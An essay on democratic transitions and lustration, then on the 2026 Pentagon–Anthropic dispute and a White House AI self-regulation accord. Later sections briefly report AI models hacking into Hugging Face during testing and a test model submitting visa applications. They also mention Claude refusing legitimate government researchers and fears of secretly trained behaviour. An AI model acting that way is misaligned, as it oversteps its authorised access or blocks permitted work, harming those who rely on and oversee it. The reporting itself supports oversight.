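Albertus and Menaldo (2013) studied democracy and redistribution in countries around the world from 1972 to 2008. They used three measures of redistribution: spending on education, health and housing; spending on welfare and social insurance; and taxes on income, profits and capital gains. Democracy was associated with more redistribution only where elites had been politically weak during the transition, for instance because a revolution threatened them. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution.

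Studies differ on how common such inheritances are. Albertus and Menaldo report that 71% of new democracies since 1800 inherited a constitution designed under a dictatorship. In *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, Fearon and Francois used the same classification of constitutions but a different list of transitions, limited to 1946 to 2004, and found such inheritances in 37 of 77 cases, or 48%. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Albertus and Menaldo count South Africa as having inherited its constitution, although an elected assembly replaced the interim text in 1996, following principles that the outgoing government had helped to negotiate.

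The larger difficulty is that an elite strong enough to dictate a constitution is probably strong enough to resist taxes without one, so the constitution may reflect the elite's power rather than cause low spending. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the two with instrumental variables, which are factors that influenced which constitution a country got but could not have affected redistribution in any other way. Nobody can fully verify that second condition. Low redistribution is also an imperfect sign of capture, since voters sometimes choose it.

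Such a constitution helps outgoing rulers by making their bargain with the new rulers easier to enforce. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that pacts between old and new rulers explain few transitions, because nobody can enforce them afterwards. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) are less pessimistic. In *Dealing with Dictators*, they found that former dictators were less likely to face punishment when they left behind a constitution of their own. Requiring a very large majority for amendments makes a promise to the old elite more believable, but it also stops the new government from correcting a bad bargain.

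### How an elite can lose its offices and keep its power

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) offers a theory of why changing formal rules may achieve so little. It distinguishes the power that institutions grant, such as votes and offices, from power that people obtain by other means, such as lobbying, bribery, intimidation or armed force. An elite that loses institutional power can acquire more of the other kind.

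In a simplified version of their model, the elite spends a total of T on informal power, and each unit spent buys φ units of influence. Democracy gives citizens an advantage of η. Citizens' ability to organise also varies unpredictably from year to year. The elite gets the economic rules it wants with probability

F(φT − η)

where F rises with the elite's net advantage, the amount in brackets. Under dictatorship η is zero. Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in, which happens when

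φ · f(φT − η) · R = 1

Here f is the slope of F, and R is what that member gains if the elite wins. Democracy hasn't changed φ or R, so the condition holds at the same net advantage as before. The elite therefore raises T by exactly η/φ. If η is 10 and φ is 2, it spends 5 units more and wins just as often as under the dictatorship. The extra spending makes the elite poorer, but the economic rules stay the same.

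Citizens don't respond the same way because there are too many of them. Each would bear the full burden of his own effort but receive only a tiny share of the benefit, so most leave the effort to others. A small elite has much less of this problem because each member gets a large share of what the group wins.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a transition to democracy can make a lasting difference if democracy limits what an elite can do with its informal power, or if economic rules are hard to change. Under either condition, whoever holds power tends to keep it for a while. If political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the result can be a "captured democracy", which survives but chooses economic rules that suit the elite. One of their examples is the American South, where planters lost their slaves in the Civil War and lost political control for some years, but kept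 most of their land. They used violence, restrictions on workers' movement and, later, laws that stopped black citizens from voting to preserve a supply of cheap labour well into the twentieth century.

The model is weaker evidence than any of the statistical studies. It shows that elites can fully make up for lost power under stated assumptions, and the historical examples illustrate this without testing it. No one has measured what share of their lost power elites usually recover. Still, the model gives a reason to check whether the old elite has kept the land, money or weapons to buy influence.

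Fearon and Francois describe such a case in Myanmar. After winning the 2015 election, Aung San Suu Kyi's party could pass laws but could not carry them out in the areas the military controlled. The army had kept its weapons and a written constitution that favoured it. When the party won again by a landslide in 2020, the army seized power within three months.

### Exposing secret collaborators or dismissing known ones

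Governments that act against the old regime's people can dismiss those who served it openly or reveal those who served it in secret. Nalepa argues in *After Authoritarianism* that these policies have different effects and that earlier writers were wrong to lump them together. A purge removes people whose role everyone knows, such as secret police officers or party officials. Nalepa uses "lustration" more narrowly than many writers, for checks that reveal hidden ties, such as those of an opposition leader who once informed on his friends.

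The argument depends on blackmail. Suppose a newly elected politician who was once an informer for the dictatorship has promised to tax businesses that grew rich under it. A former officer who kept the politician's file can offer to stay silent in return for a vote against the tax. The politician will give in if exposure would hurt him more than breaking his promise. Once the state has published the file, the officer can no longer blackmail him with it. Dismissing the officer wouldn't have prevented the blackmail, because he could have taken a copy of the file.

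Unlike exposing secret informers, purging people for jobs they held openly does not protect elected politicians from blackmail, because there is no secret to reveal. A purge may prevent sabotage or disloyalty, but the state loses the skills of the people it dismisses. In Poland in 1990, 49 regional commissions decided which former secret police officers could work for the new service. The share they rejected varied a good deal by region and was not highest where repression had been worst. Iraq's 2003 purge also removed people for jobs they had held openly. South Africa's amnesty relied on disclosure, but of crimes rather than informers.

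Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies*, formalized the blackmail argument and tested it on data from 84 countries that had become democracies since 1946. They found evidence that revealing collaborators helps politicians represent their voters, though the benefit depends on how severe the law is and how much exposure would hurt those named. Successful blackmail leaves no public record, so they had to infer it from how well politicians represent their voters, which many other things affect.

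Selection bias is a problem here too. *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism* (Gonzalez-Ocantos 2024) recounts Nalepa's earlier finding that some opposition movements in Eastern Europe avoided punishing their former rulers because the movements themselves were full of informers. The countries with the most politicians to blackmail were therefore among the least likely to open their files. Those that did open them may have had better-behaved politicians from the start, in which case comparing the two groups would make disclosure look more useful than it was.

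Waiting is also risky, because later governments can still use files that were left unopened. Nalepa has asked whether failing to deal with the past can help erode democracy later. Poland passed its first working lustration law only in 1997. In 2006 a new government extended the checks to journalists, academics and company directors, perhaps several hundred thousand people. The constitutional court struck down much of that law the following year.

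## Armed forces as users of AI: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the military exemptions in AI law

The Brazilian school heads and Polish secret policemen lost their posts because somebody else had taken power. In 2026 the American government excluded the AI developer Anthropic without taking over its models, staff or computers. The Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, wanted to use the company's Claude models for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Almost no AI law applies to armed forces, so the two sides were fighting over the terms of a contract.

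### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, according to a March 2026 preliminary injunction ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

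That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

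An American military operation abroad made the argument worse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify it as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's part in it. Nobody has established what the executive was worried about. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The appeals judges in Washington took the episode more seriously. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied on evidence that Anthropic had said an operation would break its terms.

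Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first treated it as too dangerous to use. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

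### The bans of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

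On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. Michael had written the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, the day before. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Why two courts disagreed

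Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws at issue have different routes of appeal. The first, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
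|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Punishment for public criticism | Yes | No |
| Skipped procedures | Serious | Harmless |
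| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, and that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government's explanation had changed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic then showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company could not access or change a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, or even see what users typed. The government's lawyers instead raised a narrower concern, that the company might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could do the same.

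The Pentagon also did not follow the required procedure. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also struck down Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis, and blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

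Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which did not say that Lin had misread Section 3252. The decision depended on the word "manipulate" in FASCSA, which the two judges took to mean arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did this with "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

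The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no milder option. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges let him make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude. They doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, since its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They agreed that the Pentagon had failed to give the company advance notice, but thought this made no difference to the outcome.

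Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list about sabotage and malicious functions and should mean something similar. Under the majority's reading, she warned, any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction must give in to the Secretary or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. National Law Review notes that this reading could also cover ordinary business practices. A software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government its service, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product.

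Part of the majority's evidence looks weak. The judges cited a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The case shows that trained refusals can hinder legitimate government work, but it is little evidence of how often Claude Gov refused soldiers.

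The two courts also drew different conclusions about free speech from the same events. The majority noted that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic for years while the company publicly advocated for AI safety, and acted against it only when it refused a contract term. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. The memo supports both readings, because it lists the contract terms first and the publicity afterwards. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company, or why the Treasury and the housing finance agency had to give up Claude too.

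### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's records describe the threats it had in mind. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians.

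The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading, which would apply to any supplier whose product can refuse or restrict a use. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

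The two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work but free to sell to civilian agencies. Defence contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon contracts that apply the FASCSA ban, but may use it for unrelated business.

### The case for the Pentagon

A military commander has to know whether a system will work before relying on it. Claude's makers train it to decline some requests, and nobody can tell from the model exactly which ones it will decline. Rao called it a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing reduces this uncertainty but can't cover every situation in a war, and it must be repeated for each new version. A supplier that can withhold or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, according to the America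 First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

The Pentagon's other argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a President and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove a private company's chief executive. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The limits could still cause trouble, because the two sides might disagree about what they cover. For example, a missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets could count as a lethal autonomous weapon under some readings of the clause. A commander under rocket attack would not want to phone Anthropic for permission, but Michael said that the company's leaders had told him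 in December that the Pentagon would have to call if it needed an exception.

This is a strong case for buying from someone else, but a much weaker one for the designation, since Anthropic had offered to leave and help with the handover. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out of its contractors' work. But Michael's memo did not mention this, and Lin noted that existing rules already place limits on hiring barred companies as subcontractors.

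### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic said that its models were not yet reliable enough to select and kill people without a human checking. It never claimed the right to choose military operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's limits came from its understanding of the models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer that warns a customer against using a product for something it cannot do safely is giving useful advice, even if the advice is unwelcome. The Pentagon had also worked under these limits for about a year without recording any supply-chain concern.

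The surveillance limit rests on a different argument, because Claude would probably be good at surveillance. American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Until recently they had too few analysts to combine these records into a file on each of millions of people, but AI removes that obstacle. Amodei argued that the law was not written with this in mind. On that view, "all lawful uses" offers little protection, since surveillance may be lawful only because Congress has not yet updated the law.

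A company that declines to sell a service hasn't made law for anyone else, and the Pentagon can go to a competitor. This answers the objection that Congress should change the law and a company should not do so by contract. The answer would be weaker if one developer were so far ahead that the armed forces had no real alternative, since its terms of service would then in effect decide what the military could do.

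### Who replaced Claude, and on what terms

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Google's Gemini had been the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in the same week as the ultimatum, according to press reports. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the ban.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It would run the models from the cloud, with its own safety controls. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed such safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI's weapons clause, as the company described it, depends on existing law and policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control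 over some weapon, the clause would no longer bar the models from directing it independently, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. One of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. People who used Claude as an office assistant probably had to do little more than learn a new tool.

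Military systems took longer. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been 1 September. Mondaq gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work as 30 September. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer some of what they sold to the government. The Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Claude, but as of mid-October it had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly, Steptoe reports. Companies were unsure whether the ban covered an accounting program that happened to run on Claude. Some may remove all Anthropic products to be safe, which would give the Pentagon part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

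Meanwhile, parts of the government were trying to get Anthropic's newest model. In April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and briefed officials at several agencies. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### How AI laws leave armed forces out

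European law would not have settled the argument over the two limits, because the main AI laws there exclude military use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company working for one. The drafters' stated reasons were that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states and that international law is a better place for rules on lethal force.

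The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A company that sells a system to both soldiers and hospitals has to comply with the Act for its sales to hospitals. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks before selling them in Europe, and an army that buys the commercial version benefits from that work. But the Act places no duties on the army. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but doesn't cover an intelligence service's use of it there for national security.

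The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024, and the United States signed it that September. The convention excludes national defence entirely, as does the organisation's founding statute of 1949. Governments don't have to apply the convention to their national security work either, but it still requires that work to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. A citizen whose government used AI to spy on the whole population could cite that requirement, but the convention has no comparable provision for someone facing a government's autonomous weapon.

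Armed forces must still follow the law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever technology they use. The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, which requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. But the directive does not ban these weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

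### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to their review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement should be binding.

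The group's working draft describes these weapons as systems that can select and attack a target without a human stepping in. It takes a two-part approach that many governments favour, which would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict and restrict the rest, for example by limiting the kinds of target and where and how long a weapon may operate. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

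The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Russia has long opposed new binding rules, and the United States has argued that existing law is adequate. In the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution calling for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution. The General Assembly could start its own treaty negotiations without the opposing countries, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and the leading military powers could likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

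The limit Anthropic asked for went further than any treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and what counted as lawful depended mostly on the general law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's own directive.

### Exemptions or separate rules

Exempting armed forces makes AI laws easier to pass, because governments guard their control of defence closely. Both European texts might have failed if they had tried to cover it. The exemptions also have a practical basis. A hospital can publish how it tested an AI system, but an army that published the weaknesses of its targeting software would help the enemy. Civilian regulators also mostly lack the security clearances to check such systems and the military knowledge to judge them.

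Because of the military exemptions in AI law, the remaining limits written specifically for AI come from the armed forces' own directives and from suppliers' contracts. Contracts can be a weak safeguard. When Anthropic held to its limits in 2026, the Pentagon replaced it within hours. A law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and would spare developers from choosing between their principles and their government contracts. It would also meet the Pentagon's main complaint, because elected politicians would have set the limits.

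The ozone treaty is somewhat encouraging because it ended halon production for armed forces too, although the American army still extended its need for halon by decades. AI would be harder to control. Inspectors can weigh a tank of halon, but to find out how an army has used a model, they would have to rely mainly on logs that the army keeps.

Separate rules look most practical for domestic surveillance. A legislature can limit how its intelligence services treat its own citizens without waiting for Russia or China to agree, and many democracies already have courts or committees with the clearances to check secret surveillance. Congress could, for example, require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased records about an American. Agencies would lose some useful information, but foreign armies would gain little advantage from this.

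Autonomous weapons are more difficult, because a country that gives them up alone may face an enemy that has not. A government could still accept rules that would do little to hinder its forces in combat, such as testing a model under realistic conditions, recording who approved its use, and reporting serious failures to a cleared inspector outside the chain of command. Congress set a rough precedent in 1946, with the roles reversed, when it gave military officers the right to see the civilian Atomic Energy Commission's papers. Civilian inspectors would need the same access to the military's AI, and a way to take a disagreement to someone other than the defence secretary.

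## The White House accord of 2026: developers helping to govern themselves

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 29 September he had lunch at the White House with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology leaders. Trump and six of the guests, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI), an agreement on how AI companies should check their own work. The head of one AI developer had drafted the accord, which left developers in charge of their models.

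### One page, four layers

In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a milder proposal, which Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, traces to Zuckerberg's conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia gathered support, and officials helped shape the text.

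Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei signed the accord, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several guests who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and two executives from Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so two of the companies that could cut off a developer's computing power made no promises under the accord.

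The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It would look especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models that hack into systems when nobody meant them to. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A board committee would receive all their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The four layers do not require a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public, or to hold back a model that fails.

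The accord has no legal force, penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote, however, that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that some officials still expect the accord's audits and board reports to carry serious consequences under securities law. Directors who have read an auditor's warning can't safely let the company tell investors that all is well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive their customers. But securities law protects investors, not people whom a model might harm. A company could tell its shareholders that its safeguards were poor and release the model without breaking that law.

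### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and came from Silicon Valley; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo calling the company a supply-chain risk. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, among the members of the wider group.

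The charter the group adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the group's leaders divided the work. Ferguson took law enforcement, Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Sacks was to lead a study of AI's risks. Clayton and the national cyber director would oversee how companies carry out the accord. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

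Michael's job is to design a system through which developers warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to break its safety rules.) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the four leaders' warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

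The Pentagon has people with the clearances and skills to understand a serious breach, which is a fair reason to give it this job, but Michael is an awkward choice. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says his department has agreements to run AI from SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia on its classified networks. Those companies would be telling a customer that their products had misbehaved, and Anthropic would be telling the man who had it excluded. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he has also threatened to use export controls against developers that don't cooperate. Such a threat may extract reports of incidents that would come out anyway, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer those that only their own staff know about. American aviation deals with this problem by having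 NASA, which can't suspend anyone's licence, collect pilots' confidential reports of mistakes.

### The December deadlines

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set the accord's first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

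Outsiders can at least check whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year. But that deadline falls a month before the companies must settle the minimum standards for what the auditors will check. The signatories agreed in September to meet regularly and set industry standards themselves, so the companies under audit may also decide what counts as passing.

### What Amodei wants Congress to do

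Some developers have asked for stricter rules than these. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory safety tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). On 30 November he published an outline of a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek) describe its main provisions.

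| | The accord | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Federal law, which states could make stricter |
| Risk checks | The company monitors its own models | Mandatory assessments covering training, internal use and release |
| Outside testing | An auditor whom the company hires | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Using a new model to help build the next one | No limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
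| A model that fails | The company fixes the problem | The government can block training or use |

Amodei would also require companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that abandons them can put the public at risk. He opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. He also wants tighter controls on the chips and remote computing that China can buy.

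Anthropic has applied some of this to itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to require.

OpenAI has its own blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists have also backed parts of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department license private organisations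 to judge the safety plans of the very largest developers.

### Sacks's charge of capture

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that by August 2026 he was comparing Amodei's ideas to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that companies would wait in line for approval and that China would win. Axios reported in December that he also called the November plan regulatory capture.

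His fullest argument came in September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down whenever they liked without the government's permission. He suspected that they wanted a cartel exempt from competition law, and an approval process that would replace their ordinary liability for faulty products. Amodei had named the nonprofit METR as a suitable evaluator, but Sacks denied that it was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

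Approval systems have protected established companies before. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline in 40 years. Townhall adds that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, and that Meta's freely available models would be the most exposed to a federal approval process.

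Amodei's November plan addresses some of this. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every new rule, and states could still impose stricter rules. A company seeking legal shelter would not normally request those terms. A wait before using new models for AI research would slow the leaders most, since they have the most useful models. The burden on start-ups depends on the size thresholds Congress sets. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment, though somewhat smaller companies would need annual audits.

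Anthropic also delayed its own training, roughly as Sacks had told it to. But a delay at one company doesn't slow the others, which is part of Amodei's case for a law that binds them all.

Sacks is right that Anthropic could gain. It already does much of what the plan would require, so compliance would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. But self-interest is not enough to show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires that an industry actually turn regulation away from the public interest. An industry can do that by keeping rules weak as well as by making them expensive. The accord therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's plan, because Zuckerberg drafted it, his company stood to lose from the alternative, and it gave no official any power over him. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police'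 AI* reports that Sacks praised the accord as "a new level of transparency and accountability" that needed no legislation.

### Working with industry or leaving it alone

Democrats, by contrast, attacked the accord as too weak. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that the administration had "resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative", as MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports. He said nobody knew whether Clayton would have the authority to set safety standards or review the most advanced models. Warner's complaint still largely applied in December, when the only deadlines the companies had were ones they had agreed to.

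Kupor has given the fullest defence of the administration's approach. He argues that a law written now would soon be out of date and that slowing American companies would not slow anyone else. He also says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government won't "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. Officials might check the auditors' work and bring cases under existing liability laws. The Commerce Department already reviews some of the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before or after release, but only because the companies let it.

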